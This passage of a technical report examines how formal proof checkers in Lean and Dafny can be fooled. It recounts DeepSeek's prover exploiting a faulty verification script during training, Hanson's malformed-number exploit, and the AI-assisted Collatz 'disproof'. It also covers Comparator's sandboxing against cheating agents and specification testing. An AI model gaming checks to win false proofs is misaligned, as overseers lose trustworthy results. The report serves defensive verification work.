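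Rute wondered why, in that case, the model had not used the trick more often, since it could have "solved" any problem that way. Aniva guessed that training had not gone on long enough for the trick to become dominant. The repeated use of an otherwise pointless function suggests that the reward reinforced it. Confirming this would require figures on how often the pattern appeared at different stages of training, which DeepSeek has not given the forum.

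In either case the proofs arose spontaneously. DeepSeek's script accepted them, and DeepSeek published two as examples of a new skill. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend using the strictest available verification in the reward itself. GasStationManager gives the same advice. He concedes that strict checks reduce performance, but considers this better than trying to fix the problem after training has used a lot of compute.

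### The corrected results

GasStationManager adapted SafeVerify to Lean 4.9.0 and ran it overnight on the miniF2F solutions. The tool found no theorem in the one file that used `apply?`. All the other solutions passed, although one needed almost 18 GB of memory and passed only on a larger machine.

DeepSeek sent its PutnamBench proofs to George Tsoukalas, who maintains the benchmark's leaderboard. On 3 June he reported that all 49 had passed SafeVerify. He also read the proofs alongside the informal problems and found that mistakes in two of the formal statements made them much easier. After he corrected these statements, DeepSeek's total fell to 47, which Lin uses for comparison in *Goedel-Prover-V2*. Hidden uses of `sorry` had not inflated the larger model's headline result.

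DeepSeek revised its report that summer. According to posts in the thread that Jiang started, DeepSeek acknowledges in the new version that the 7B model used the fault to pass several PutnamBench problems, and says that the 671B model's outputs did not show this behaviour. The posts give no corrected figure for the 13 additional problems.

DeepSeek also withdrew the faulty miniF2F proof. In a table of the 671B model's results, the score for one category of validation problems fell from 18 out of 18 to 17. GasStationManager took this as a sign that the larger model had produced the faulty proof after all. That inference is weak, because a smaller 7B prover could have written the proof. In the original report, Ren and colleagues explain that the validation results accumulated during training. They report that a system combining a general-purpose model and the 7B prover solved 220 of the 244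 problems (90.2%), including, by their table, all 18 in this category.

### Why "soundness bug" was the wrong name

When the fault came to light, Rute called it a soundness bug in Lean. Patrick Massot objected that a soundness bug means specifically that the kernel accepts an invalid proof. Here the kernel had accepted nothing. Lean would have rejected any later proof that used the missing theorem, so the false result could not have spread through a library. Massot thought the main mistake was in DeepSeek's pipeline, which never confirmed that the kernel had accepted the proofs.

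Rute dropped the term but defended his concern. He estimated that 99% of Lean users never run an external checker, and said a student could have used the same trick to cheat on an assignment. Luigi Massacci doubted the estimate, since anyone who writes Lean by hand soon runs into similar problems.

The disagreement is mostly about which checker people mean. Lean's kernel remained sound throughout, but DeepSeek's script, which determined the rewards and the initial scores, was not a sound proof checker. Because the flaw was in the script, rewriting the kernel would not have helped, but one extra query per theorem would have.

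### Assumptions that were there from the start

Rute contrasted the DeepSeek case, which involved a fault in Lean, with a simpler one from his own work on Graph2Tac, an earlier AI prover. His team had encountered an axiom that asserts False, the proposition that should have no proof, and had not taken care to check for it. A prover that can cite this axiom can prove any theorem. Rute mentions the case in a single sentence and doesn't say how many proofs it affected.

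Benchmarks can supply such assumptions by accident. In an audit of five Lean benchmarks, Ammanamanchi and colleagues automatically checked the problem files for axioms. The check produced 199 findings for ProverBench, which has 325 problems, and none for the other four. If an axiom states the result to be proved, a prover can cite it as the proof.

Unfinished theorems create a similar loophole. Benchmark writers usually put `sorry` where the proof should go, so a later theorem in the file can cite the unproved statement. Listing the axioms a proof depends on exposes both problems. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend using the keyword `proof_wanted` instead of `sorry`, because it displays a statement without making it available to other proofs.

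### Proof by running a program

Some axioms are used for convenience. To prove that a large number is prime, Lean's kernel can evaluate the definition of "prime" step by step, which is reliable but slow. The tactic `native_decide` instead compiles the calculation to machine code, runs it and accepts the answer through an additional axiom. The proof then depends on Lean's compiler and the compiled code being correct. Programmers can also make Lean run a faster substitute for a function without proving that it gives the same results. Ammanamanchi and colleagues note that compiler bugs and such substitutes have both led to proofs of False.

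*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, published by the security company Trail of Bits in September 2026, describes a fault in one of Lean's functions for extracting part of a string. The company's researchers found it while using GPT-5.6 to try out a new method of code review. If the requested part starts at an extremely high position, the function's logical definition returns an empty string, but the compiled version returned the whole original string.

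Ordinary evaluation therefore proves that the piece is empty, and native evaluation "proves" that it isn't. The researchers used this contradiction to derive Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines, and the editor showed blue check marks beside the result. Anthropic had recently announced a genuine 13-million-line formal proof of the theorem.

This was a deliberate demonstration. Trail of Bits emphasizes that the kernel is not at fault. The theorem's axiom list includes an entry from `native_decide` beside the three standard axioms, so anyone who allows only those three would reject the proof. The bug affected all stable versions of Lean up to 4.33.1. The developers merged a fix for its memory-safety part about three hours after the report and removed the remaining mismatch five days later.

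Some proofs by AI provers also use native evaluation, usually just to finish a calculation quickly. In *ProofGate*, Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu audited 635 proofs of miniF2F problems, 438 by DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and 197 by Kimina-Prover-72B. They found no use of `sorry` and no axioms beyond the standard three and those that express trust in the compiler. When they allowed only the standard three, all of DeepSeek's proofs and 186 of Kimina's still passed. The other 11 used `native_decide`. These proofs may well be correct, but accepting them means trusting the compiler.

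The audit suggests that hidden assumptions are rare in published proofs. It is weaker evidence about the proofs that provers produce in training, because published proofs have already passed at least one check. DeepSeek's 438 proofs are one fewer than the 439 it first released, so the audit probably began after the company withdrew the faulty one.

Yang and colleagues found that the files released as miniF2F proofs by Goedel-Prover-V2, another leading prover, contained only the benchmark's statements with `sorry` in place of each proof, so there were no proofs to audit.

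### A number that cannot exist

In January 2026 James Hanson showed that a proof can pass four of the five layers, and even some versions of the fifth. He posted another "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem, whose axiom list contained a single standard axiom, in *SafeVerify-passing kernel soundness exploit* (Hanson, 2026). The proof also passed SafeVerify and lean4checker, the usual tool for kernel replay.

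Lean files can contain custom code that runs during compilation. Hanson used such code to place a malformed object in memory where the kernel expects a natural number. The kernel's fast built-in arithmetic routines assume that every number is well formed. Given this object, they returned contradictory answers to two comparisons, which was enough to "prove" the theorem.

lean4checker and SafeVerify missed this because they load Lean's compiled files directly into memory, and a compiled file preserves the malformed object. Comparator first exports the submission as text and then reads the text back in. Written out as text, the object became the ordinary number 4,294,967,296. The comparisons then had consistent answers, and the proof failed.

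SafeVerify's author released a fix within six hours. SafeVerify was already meant to ban "unsafe" definitions, which can bypass Lean's type system, but it checked for them only after the replay, which had skipped them. The corrected version checks for them before the replay.

Henrik Böving, one of Comparator's developers, saw Hanson's exploit as one instance of a broader weakness. He thought a skilled attacker could craft other compiled files that corrupt a checker's memory, and that the only consistent defence is not to load such files at all. GasStationManager replied that the kernel should still handle numbers more robustly. Böving answered that Lean is fast for ordinary users because it was designed on the assumption that they are not attacking it, and that removing that assumption from the kernel would be very hard, perhaps impossible.

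Hanson was unsure whether to call this a soundness bug, since his code deliberately fed the kernel something that normal Lean code cannot produce. No AI prover is known to have found the trick. Someone could in principle have used it to claim prizes on TheoremMarketplace, a website that offers bounties for formal proofs, but the site was using play money at the time because its creator was not confident that the checks were robust.

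### What Comparator excludes

Comparator's developers designed it for submitters who actively try to cheat. Adamczewski and Bloom use it to score their benchmark of Erdős problems. The AI agent works in one container, an isolated environment without network access, and Comparator runs in another. They list six kinds of attack that this arrangement defeats:

| Attack | Why it fails |
|---|---|
| Altering the agent's copy of Lean, its library or the statement | Only the source text of the submission leaves the agent's container |
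| Running harmful code during compilation | Comparator compiles the submission in a sandbox and computes the verdict outside it |
| Proving a similar but different statement | The statement must be identical to the trusted copy |
| Redefining something that the statement depends on | Every definition behind the statement must also match |
| Assuming the result through an axiom or `sorry` | Comparator allows only the three standard axioms |
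| Bypassing the kernel, for example by switching off its checks | Comparator replays the whole submission through the kernel |

The first defence comes from the separate containers, so a team that ran Comparator on the agent's own machine would not have it. Native evaluation fails under the fifth defence because it needs an additional axiom.

Not every user needs such strict checks. In the discussion of Hanson's exploit, Vlad Tsyrklevich argued that few people besides AI companies have to worry about a proof built to deceive them. He was more concerned that reading another person's Lean file usually means running its code. Böving answered that Comparator is meant for automated competitions and for settling public claims that somebody has "broken" Lean.

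According to Adamczewski and Bloom, users still have to trust the kernel, Comparator itself and its sandbox. In January, Böving described the sandbox's permissions as rather coarse. They blocked network access but let a submission read and write the operating system's device files, and he wanted to restrict that access further. If the kernel wrongly accepts a proof, replaying the proof through the same kernel will not reveal the error.

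## Errors in the core of proof checkers

Comparator and the other checks in the previous section rely on a kernel to decide whether each step of a proof is valid. A soundness bug makes the kernel accept an invalid proof. It is the most serious kind of checker gap because anyone who can use it to prove a falsehood can usually prove any statement.

### Why one false proof is enough

Suppose a checker has accepted proofs of both A and not-A. From A, it follows that "A or B" holds for any statement B. Not-A rules out A, so B follows. B could be Fermat's Last Theorem, its negation, or the claim that a flight controller never stalls the aircraft.

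In Lean, `False.elim` turns, in one step, a proof of `False` into a proof or value of any type, so people who hunt for soundness bugs aim for a proof of `False`. The Lean manual shows a legitimate use of `False.elim`. If a branch of a program can never run, the programmer can prove that its conditions contradict each other and then use `False.elim` in place of the branch's return value.

A soundness bug casts doubt on proofs from people or programs that might have exploited it, but it doesn't invalidate proofs that don't use it.

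A fault in a proof checker's core could be in the logic or in the program that implements it. In a 1997 paper, Benjamin Werner showed how to translate ordinary set theory into a type theory like Lean's, and a version of that type theory back into set theory with added axioms about very large sets (Hales 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*). Mario Carneiro has constructed a set-theoretic model of Lean's own type theory. A contradiction in Lean's logic would therefore mean a contradiction in set theory, which few mathematicians expect. The Lean faults described below were all programming mistakes.

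### The Collatz "disproof"

The Collatz conjecture concerns a procedure that halves a positive whole number if it is even, and otherwise multiplies it by 3 and adds 1. Repeating this from 6 gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The conjecture is that every starting number eventually reaches 1.

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a repository of Lean code, produced with AI assistance, that appeared to prove the conjecture false. The proof contained no `sorry` and used no axioms. Lean's official kernel accepted it, and so did nanoda, an independent kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust.

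*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, by Lean's creator Leonardo de Moura (2026), explains that Kumar's proof exploited two unrelated faults. The official kernel failed to check one part of certain complicated type definitions, while nanoda checked that part but missed one kind of error. Kumar's proof put an error of that kind in the part the official kernel skipped, so both checkers accepted it. Jeremy Chen had already reported the nanoda fault, and the latest version no longer had it, but a week-old version accepted the proof.

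On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the repository to a small proof of `False` and reported the kernel fault. Lean's developers had a fix within an hour. Lean (2026) warns, in notes for the corrected version dated the same day, that the fault could also make Comparator accept an invalid proof. Comparator exports proofs as text, which had stopped Hanson's malformed number from working but left the faulty definition intact.

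The Collatz "disproof" was a deliberate demonstration. Kumar is a co-author of Candle, a verified proof checker, and he published the disproof while launching a company that uses Candle. The case shows that a person with AI help could exploit the fault, but it doesn't show that an AI prover would have found it while working on a theorem.

It is unclear how much the model contributed. Kumar thinks it was a coincidence that the two faults were found so close together, but he can't rule out that the model had seen the nanoda report. Joachim Breitner, one of Lean's developers, suggested instead that models had recently become strong enough to find this kind of fault.

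Another case from the same month supports Breitner's suggestion. Patrick Hulin had found a different soundness bug in the kernel with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, and Lean's developers released a fix on 22 July. Only custom code running in the same process as the kernel could exploit the bug. According to Lean's release notes, such code already had more direct ways to get a bad proof accepted, and the bug did not affect Comparator's users.

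In *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, Jonathan Brossard (2026) quotes de Moura's comment on the Collatz case: "This is going to keep happening." Brossard was also concerned about safety certification. The highest level of Common Criteria, an international standard for security products, requires a mathematical proof that the implementation matches its specification. A manufacturer that had used Lean for such a proof would have to recheck it with a corrected kernel. Brossard gives no example of a product certified this way.

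### Faults found since July

After the Collatz case, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI helped Lean's developers search the kernel for bugs with an AI model specialized in cybersecurity. De Moura lists six resulting fixes. Lean's release notes for version 4.33.0 list three of these as soundness fixes and a fourth as a possible one. Only one of the six bugs exposed Comparator's users, and only if they did not also run an external checker such as nanoda.

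Later in August Lean's developers fixed three more bugs that allowed a proof of `False`. Selsam had found all three with OpenAI's internal models. One was in the kernel's test of whether two expressions are equal, which could give different answers depending on which comparisons the kernel had made earlier. Lean's developers report that an OpenAI agent built two distinct exploits from this bug. Another was in a test of whether an expression is a proposition. The third was in Lean's runtime, where a counter could overflow and corrupt the kernel's memory on a machine with at least 18 GB free.

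The results for nanoda were mixed:

| Fault in the official kernel or runtime | Did nanoda catch it? |
|---|---|
| The Collatz fault | The week-old version accepted the proof, but the current one rejects it |
| Six mistakes found with OpenAI's cybersecurity model | Yes, all six |
| Equality test that depended on earlier comparisons | Yes, both exploits |
| Faulty test for propositions | No, it accepted the false proof |
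| Overflowing counter in the runtime | Not affected, because nanoda does not use Lean's runtime |

Lean's developers also guarded against faults that nobody had yet exploited. The kernel uses GMP, a library for arithmetic with large numbers, and older versions of GMP can give wrong results in rare cases. Lean now requires a newer version, and by default its kernel does not compute numbers larger than 128 MB.

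No AI prover is known to have exploited a kernel bug on its own while trying to prove something else. In December 2025, Jason Rute wrote in the Zulip Chat Archive that AIs had so far rarely exploited Lean's quirks. Much stronger models have appeared since.

One likely reason is that these faults are hard to reach by accident. According to Lean's notes for version 4.34.0, the three later faults require deliberately constructed input and don't threaten people who only check their own ordinary code. The Collatz fault required custom code that sent a definition straight to the kernel, because the part of Lean that processes ordinary source text would have rejected the definition. DeepSeek's prover, by contrast, needed only a common tactic and some library functions to get past its checking script. A prover allowed to write custom code is more likely to reach the kernel faults.

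Some people therefore suggested restricting custom code in Lean. De Moura calls this misguided, because an attacker can bypass source text by writing Lean's compiled files directly. He thinks the kernel has to reject every bad definition, whatever produced it.

### More kernels or smaller ones

If two kernels have different faults, a false proof must exploit a fault in each to pass both. De Moura concludes that checking with an independent kernel still works, because the Collatz proof needed two distinct faults and one of them had already been fixed. He adds that users need current versions of both kernels.

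Two kernels can also share a fault. lean4lean, a kernel Carneiro is writing in Lean, had the Collatz fault because its code for these type definitions was ported from the official kernel. nanoda's test for propositions had the same weakness as the official kernel's, although Bailey had written nanoda as a separate program. Programmers who implement the same rules may make the same mistakes, so a second kernel gives less protection than an unrelated check would.

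The Lean Kernel Arena is a website that runs many kernels on the same test files, which makes differences between the kernels easier to find. One of its tests, "nested-unused-param", contains the Collatz fault. Of the 19 entries, 15 correctly reject the file and two return no verdict. The two that accept it are an old version of the official kernel and a program that, judging by its name, only reads the file. Several of the others have names that resemble nanoda's, so they may not be independent of it. A test like this only keeps a known fault from returning.

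Lawrence Paulson, who develops the proof assistant Isabelle, is more sceptical of independent checkers. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), written two days after the fault was reported, he said he knew of no case in which one had caught a soundness error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. He compares storing complete proofs for a second checker to towing a spare car that turns out not to work either.

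The OpenAI results partly address this objection, because nanoda rejected most of the false proofs that got past the official kernel. But researchers had built those proofs to test the kernel, and no independent checker found an error in a proof that people already believed.

Paulson's remedy is to put less in the kernel. Lean's kernel has built-in rules for recursive data types such as lists and trees, and these rules contained the Collatz fault. In Isabelle and the related systems HOL Light and HOL4, the kernel contains only a few basic principles, and everything else, including recursive types, must be built from them. This is tedious, but a mistake in the construction can't produce a contradiction because the kernel checks the result. Paulson acknowledges that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too. He recommends HOL Light or HOL4 to people who care most about soundness, and ultimately Candle,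 a verified version of HOL Light.

Moving Lean's mathematical library to Candle would take a lot of work. Hales puts the library at nearly 300,000 theorems, and Candle can't check them as they stand because it uses a different logic. Breitner's *lean-inductive-models* adopts part of Paulson's approach within Lean. It translates complicated type definitions into simpler ones and checks those instead, and it caught both exploits of the faulty equality test.

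### Kernels with a proof of their own

A verified kernel comes with a formal proof that it does not accept contradictions. When the Collatz fault became public, the proof for lean4lean did not yet cover the kind of type definition involved. De Moura says anyone trying to finish that part of the proof would have found the fault. In October he expected the work to take a few more months.

By then Lean's developers had another verified kernel, con-leche. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, reports that Claude wrote both the kernel and its proof under Breitner's close supervision. The proof shows that whenever con-leche accepts a collection of definitions and theorems, they have a model in set theory. `False` has no model, so con-leche can't accept a proof of it unless set theory is inconsistent or something outside the proof goes wrong. Con-leche checks Lean's whole mathematical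 library in only about 100 seconds on eight threads.

This guarantee still depends on the official kernel, which checked con-leche's proof. A fault in that kernel could in principle have hidden a mistake, but only if con-leche had a real error and its proof relied on the fault.

The compiler and runtime are another weak point, because con-leche's proof does not cover them. Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and then proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same checking algorithm. Since con-ron uses a different compiler and runtime, the same fault is unlikely to affect both checkers.

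Consistency is also an incomplete specification for a kernel, because a program that rejected every proof would satisfy it. con-leche does not have this flaw, since it accepts the whole library.

Since version 4.35.0, users can check a project with the official kernel and all four alternatives in one command. The command also runs a version of the official kernel that stops when it detects memory corruption.

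This defence is harder to apply to very large proofs. In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog Xena, Kevin Buzzard describes trying to compile Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. His own computer ran out of memory, and he succeeded only after Anthropic gave him access to one with 96 cores and 500 GB of memory. Another Lean project already exceeds 50 million lines. De Moura writes that the current way of running external kernels does not scale to projects of this size, and that Lean needs a more compact export format and checkers that can recheck only what has changed.

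### A bet on the next false proof

In September 2026 two specialists in formal methods bet $256, for charity, on whether a false AI proof would fool experts within a year. The proof must pass Comparator and attract the attention of at least two experienced Lean programmers on the community's forum, for instance by claiming an important result. The flaw, which can be a bug in Lean or a subtle error in the statement, must then go undiscovered for at least 48 hours.

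The bettor who expects this to happen works in cybersecurity and formal methods. He argues that AI companies have strong financial reasons to train models on theorem proving, because a machine can check the results, and that reinforcement learning keeps producing models that cheat. He also thinks it is unclear whether OpenAI was looking for all the kernel faults it found, or whether a model found some by accident while pursuing a reward. The release notes for version 4.34.0 attribute three of the faults to adversarial testing, which suggests that the search for those three was deliberate.

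His opponent writes and reviews custom Lean code at the Mathlib Initiative, which supports Lean's mathematical library. He also expects more soundness bugs and more cheating, but he thinks experts will notice quickly. They can inspect a Lean proof at every stage of processing, and an exploit that looks normal at one stage often looks strange at another. For example, Lean reports an error when someone writes the bad definition from the Collatz proof back out as ordinary source code. Custom code that interferes with checking also has to call a few distinctive functions, which reviewers can search for. Comparator's exported text can't run code, so experts can examine it safely.

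The Collatz proof offers some support for the second bettor, since his opponent concedes that anyone who reviewed it, including Claude, could tell it was a cheat. But the proof's conclusion was sensational enough to invite suspicion, and a false proof of something mathematicians already believe might get less scrutiny. The second bettor worries most about an exploit buried in an enormous proof, and admits he has given little thought to misleading statements.

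A misleading statement may be the easier way to fool experts, because adding kernels does not prevent it. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, demonstrated this with a version of Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. His statement in effect required p + q − n to be 0, rather than p + q to equal n. Lean's subtraction on natural numbers returns 0 when the true answer is negative, so the primes 3 and 3 satisfy the statement for every even n from 6 upwards. For n = 20, for example, Lean evaluates 6 − 20 as 0. All six kernel checks in an online version of Comparator correctly accepted the proof, because it is valid for the statement as written. Among the 999,998 even numbers that Karazoupis tested, 3 + 3 was the correct sum only for 6.

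An expert who reads that statement closely would probably spot the subtraction within minutes. Other statements are much harder to read. Buzzard describes a recent formal proof, by the company Axiom, of the classification of finite simple groups. The statement of the theorem depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. He has not met anyone who claims to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases in the classification. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it.

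## Testing a specification before relying on it

Karazoupis's altered version of Goldbach's conjecture passed six kernel checks because it was a valid theorem, so more kernels would not have exposed the mistake. A proof connects one formal object to another, such as a program to its specification. A person's intention is not a formal object, so nobody can prove that a specification matches it. Writing the intention down in logic only produces another specification, which may also be wrong.

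People can test a specification because they usually know what they want in particular cases. Someone who asks for the largest element of [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] wants 5, so this one case is enough to refute a specification that also accepts 100. Passing tests, however many, does not confirm that a specification is correct.

### One small specification

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SpecRL*, use this Dafny specification as an example:

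```
method Max(a: array<nat>) returns (m: int)
  requires a.Length > 0
  ensures forall k :: 0 <= k < a.Length ==> m >= a[k]
```

The program scans an array of natural numbers and returns the largest, or −1 if the array is empty. The postcondition requires the result to be at least as large as every element. Dafny verifies the program, but the specification has two defects. It doesn't require the result to be an element of the array, and its precondition excludes empty arrays even though the program handles them.

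### Facts that should follow

A sanity lemma is a simple fact that ought to follow from a specification or definition. For example, a test could call `Max` on [5] and assert that the result is 5. Dafny verifies a call using only the method's contract, not its code. The contract guarantees only that m is at least 5, so Dafny rejects the assertion even though the program does return 5. The test passes once the contract also requires m to be an element of the array.

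*Formal Conjectures* encourages contributors to write such lemmas for every new definition. Tests and supporting lemmas make up 36.4% of the collection's statements, and about 98% of them have proofs in the repository.

These lemmas can expose errors like one in an early definition of polynomial growth in the collection. A group has polynomial growth if, for some constants C and d, products of up to n generators give at most C·n^d distinct elements. The first Lean definition required this for every natural number n, including 0. At n = 0 there is still one element, the identity, but C·0^d is 0 for every d above 0. Setting d = 0 avoids this problem but allows only bounded growth. The definition therefore excluded the grid of integer points in the plane, a standard example of polynomial growth, and any attempt to prove that the grid qualifies would have failed.

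Sanity lemmas cover only what their author thought of. *SHADOWBENCH* (2026) points out that a formal statement can pass every such test and still differ from the intended one.

### Attempts to refute or exploit it

Suppose the author repairs `Max` by deleting the precondition and always requiring m to be an element of the array. An empty array has no elements, so no program can satisfy this version. Trying to prove the negation, that no correct program exists, exposes the mistake at once. The correct version requires m to be an element of the array if the array is non-empty, and −1 otherwise.

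One can also look for an obviously wrong program that meets the specification. The sum of an array of natural numbers is at least as large as each element, so a program that returns the sum satisfies the original specification of `Max`.

A third test is to evaluate the precondition on an ordinary input. Suppose the author wants the elements of an array to be distinct and requires a[i] ≠ a[j] for all positions i and j. This precondition is false for every non-empty array because it includes the case i = j. Evaluating it on [3, 1, 4] reveals the error.

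Automatic provers can do much of this testing on mathematical statements. *Maestro* (Li, Shui and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a prover that flags a statement as possibly false must supply a counterexample checked in Lean.

*Reliable Evaluation and Benchmarks for Statement Autoformalization* (2024) corrected ProofNet, a benchmark of 371 undergraduate problems, by reading every statement, searching for counterexamples and contradictory hypotheses, and running a prover to see whether its proofs exploited flaws that the readers had missed. Three rounds of these checks found mistakes in 118 entries.

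Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checkers on about 10,000 problems from 13 versions of Lean benchmarks. Of the 4,833 findings, 398 came with a machine-checked certificate, such as a counterexample. The rest were warnings, for instance about a division with no proof that the divisor isn't zero.

Refuting a formal statement can also expose conditions that specialists take for granted. *h1* (2026) describes a Lean version of a four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture that omitted the Hausdorff condition, which requires any two distinct points to have neighbourhoods that don't overlap. Non-Hausdorff spaces made the statement false. The corrected file includes the condition and a Lean counterexample to the old statement.

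### Changing the program on purpose

Mutation testing makes small changes to a program and checks each changed version, or mutant, against the same specification. A mutant of `Max` that adds 1 to the result still passes verification, which shows that the postcondition is too weak. A mutant without the line that handles empty arrays also passes, which suggests that the precondition excludes empty arrays.

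*DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) recounts a gap in the specification of IronFleet, a verified distributed system. IronFleet's code carried out each request exactly once, but the specification didn't require this. When other researchers disabled the code that removed duplicate requests, the system still verified.

*MutDafny* (Amaral, Mendes and Campos, 2025) generated 118,458 mutants, or slightly altered copies, of 794 Dafny programs. On average, a program's specification ruled out 82% of its mutants. One person spent eight hours inspecting 284 of the mutants that were not ruled out, drawn from 24 files. Of these, 77 pointed to five weak specifications, 157 (more than half) were harmless because they behaved exactly like the original program, and 50 were inconclusive.

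Silva and colleagues avoid this by running each surviving mutant and the original on the same inputs. If the outputs differ, the specification permits more than one result. To show that a specification permits only one, they call the method twice on the same input and have Dafny prove from the contract that the results are equal. With the membership clause, two results of `Max` on a non-empty array are both elements of that array, so each is at least as large as the other and they are equal.

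On 3,910 methods, the tool automatically identified 3,055 of 3,323 weak specifications (91.9%) and 515 of 587 strong ones (87.7%). The researchers classified the remaining 340 with additional work, so these are true detection rates, at least for short benchmark programs. The results also revealed labelling errors. In files with a single method, 252 of 359 specifications that a language model had been asked to make strong were weak. Human annotators had wrongly labelled another 19 as strong.

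"Strong" here means only that the specification permits exactly one output for each input. A specification that requires the smallest element is just as strong, but it is useless to someone who wants the largest. People may also deliberately allow several outputs, for example when any shortest route is acceptable.

Instead of changing the program, Huang and colleagues use negative tests like VERINA's, which pair inputs with wrong outputs. The middle version below has no precondition and requires membership for non-empty arrays, but leaves the result for empty arrays open:

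| Input | Wrong output | Original | Membership added | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] | 14 (the sum) | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] | 100 | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] | 3 | rejects | rejects | rejects |
| [] | 99 | accepts | accepts | rejects |

*Spec-Harness* (Misu, Lopes and colleagues, 2026) tests preconditions and postconditions separately, because a single score can hide what needs fixing. It checks whether each one rejects good behaviour and whether it accepts bad behaviour. Of 14,936 specifications that had passed a Java verifier, 22.7% had no postcondition. Only 35.6% both held on most valid runs and rejected most wrong outputs.

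Mutation scores can also be misleading. In one example, an empty specification scored 9% because the verifier failed on some mutants for unrelated reasons. An exact specification scored only 94% because two mutants behaved like the original.

### A second version and a translation back

Another approach, which CLEVER also used, is to formalize the same idea twice, independently, and try to prove the two versions equivalent. A second author might define the result of `Max` as the last element of a sorted copy of the array. For the array `[5]`, the original specification accepts 6 but the second doesn't, so the equivalence proof fails and someone has to find out why. If both versions exclude empty arrays, the comparison won't reveal that defect.

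Equivalence is also hard to establish automatically. In *Beyond Compilation* (2026), an automatic test could certify it for only some statements, and judges and reviewers had to assess the rest. *AIProver* (2026) compares Lean theorems with reference versions in Mizar, another proof language. No prover can decide whether statements in two languages agree, so language models judge them, and a candidate must pass four of these judgments.

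Back-translation turns the formal text into ordinary prose so that it can be compared with the original request. For `Max`, a good translation would be "for a non-empty array, returns an integer no smaller than any element". A careful reader would notice that this doesn't require the result to be an element of the array or specify what happens when the array is empty. In *Beyond LLM Judge*, Mei and Douglas (2026) use one model to translate Lean into English and another to compare the result with the source. They first remove comments from the Lean code so that the translator must rely on the code itself.

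### How often AI judges miss errors

Mei and Douglas measured how many faulty Lean statements different methods accepted. Their combined method flags a statement if any of four checks finds a problem: a direct reading by GPT-5.5, the back-translation, a vacuity check, or a numerical test that evaluates both sides of a formula at sample points.

| Method | Special functions: missed, of 289 | Graduate problems: missed, of 106 | ProofNet: missed, of 204 | Correct statements flagged in each set |
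|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 72 (25%) | 24 (23%) | 44 (22%) | 12%, 3%, 1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 28 (10%) | 10 (9%) | 26 (13%) | 18%, 11%, 8% |
| Combined method | 5 (2%) | 3 (3%) | 14 (7%) | 45%, 38%, 15% |

The combined method missed far fewer errors, but it flagged nearly half of the correct statements about special functions. The researchers developed it on that material, so its result there may overstate its accuracy. Both models missed more errors when they judged 16 statements at once. *ReForm* (2025) reported an earlier test in which AI judges erred on about 14% of 859 expert-labelled statements, counting both misses and false alarms.

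These rates depend on labels that may be wrong. The first ProofNet audit found mistakes in 32% of entries, *ReForm*'s annotators found them in 38.5%, and the labels that Mei and Douglas used mark 204 of 367 statements (56%) as incorrect. The audits used different versions and standards, so the earlier ones didn't necessarily miss all the additional mistakes that later ones found.

In one case, every AI judge accepted a theorem with contradictory hypotheses. The source lists the zeros of a function in order of increasing absolute value, but the Lean version orders them by their real parts. The function has zeros with real parts arbitrarily close to 0, so no zero can come first. Mei and Douglas found the error by replacing the theorem's conclusion with a meaningless symbol. The proof still compiled, so it didn't depend on the conclusion.

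In another case, the Lean statement faithfully translated a false claim. The judges correctly found that the two texts matched, and only the numerical test showed that the claim fails for the function e^z.

### The *Annals* audit

The 50 theorems from the *Annals of Mathematics* were a harder test for AI auditors, because mathematicians had already reviewed the Lean statements. Browning and colleagues had Claude Fable 5 audit each file, then GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, then Claude Fable 5 again. These audits found mistakes in 11 of the 50 formalizations, so human review had missed errors in at least 22% of the files.

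In the prompt, the models were told to check special cases and invited to look for a simple proof or disproof, described as "a wonderful outcome". The audits found assumptions missing from seven published theorems, and most of these assumptions concerned such special cases. One theorem about random polynomials is false for degree 2, and another needs a certain set to be non-empty. Human reviewers had already caught slips in two other papers, including a definition that used "least" instead of "greatest".

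Browning and colleagues don't report how many errors each model found or how many false alarms the mathematicians had to dismiss. The total number of errors is also unknown, so the audit's detection rate can't be calculated. AI systems later proved 40 of the theorems, so those statements are very unlikely to be false, but some could still be weaker than intended.

### Auditors with the same blind spots

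An auditor may misread a statement in the same way as its author, especially if both are language models trained on similar text. Two auditors that each miss 10% of errors will together miss only 1% if their mistakes are unrelated, but still 10% if they miss the same ones. Judges from different companies all accepted the theorem about zeros, which shows that auditors can miss the same error.

Attempts to exploit a specification are less vulnerable to this problem. A prover that finds a two-line proof of a supposedly hard theorem, or a program that returns the sum but satisfies the specification for `Max`, exposes a flaw even if no one suspected it. A machine can check the proof or program, so a person only has to decide whether it is what the author wanted.

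Trying to prove or disprove a statement exposes an error only if the error makes the statement false or much easier, and only if the search succeeds. If the error replaces one hard problem with another, every attempt may fail. A prover can also miss false statements. In the sample of 100 statements from *Formal Conjectures*, four were impossible, but AlphaProof disproved none in ten runs at either of two search budgets. A failed attempt is therefore weak evidence that a statement is right, unless the same prover can find comparable errors that people have planted.

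## Whether stronger search finds more unintended solutions

A prover that can find a flaw in a formal statement is useful while people are testing the statement, but once they rely on it, the prover can use the flaw to pass without solving the intended problem. This is a reason to expect stronger search to find more unintended solutions, but "stronger" can mean making more attempts, choosing from a larger space of candidates, or using a more capable model to write each candidate.

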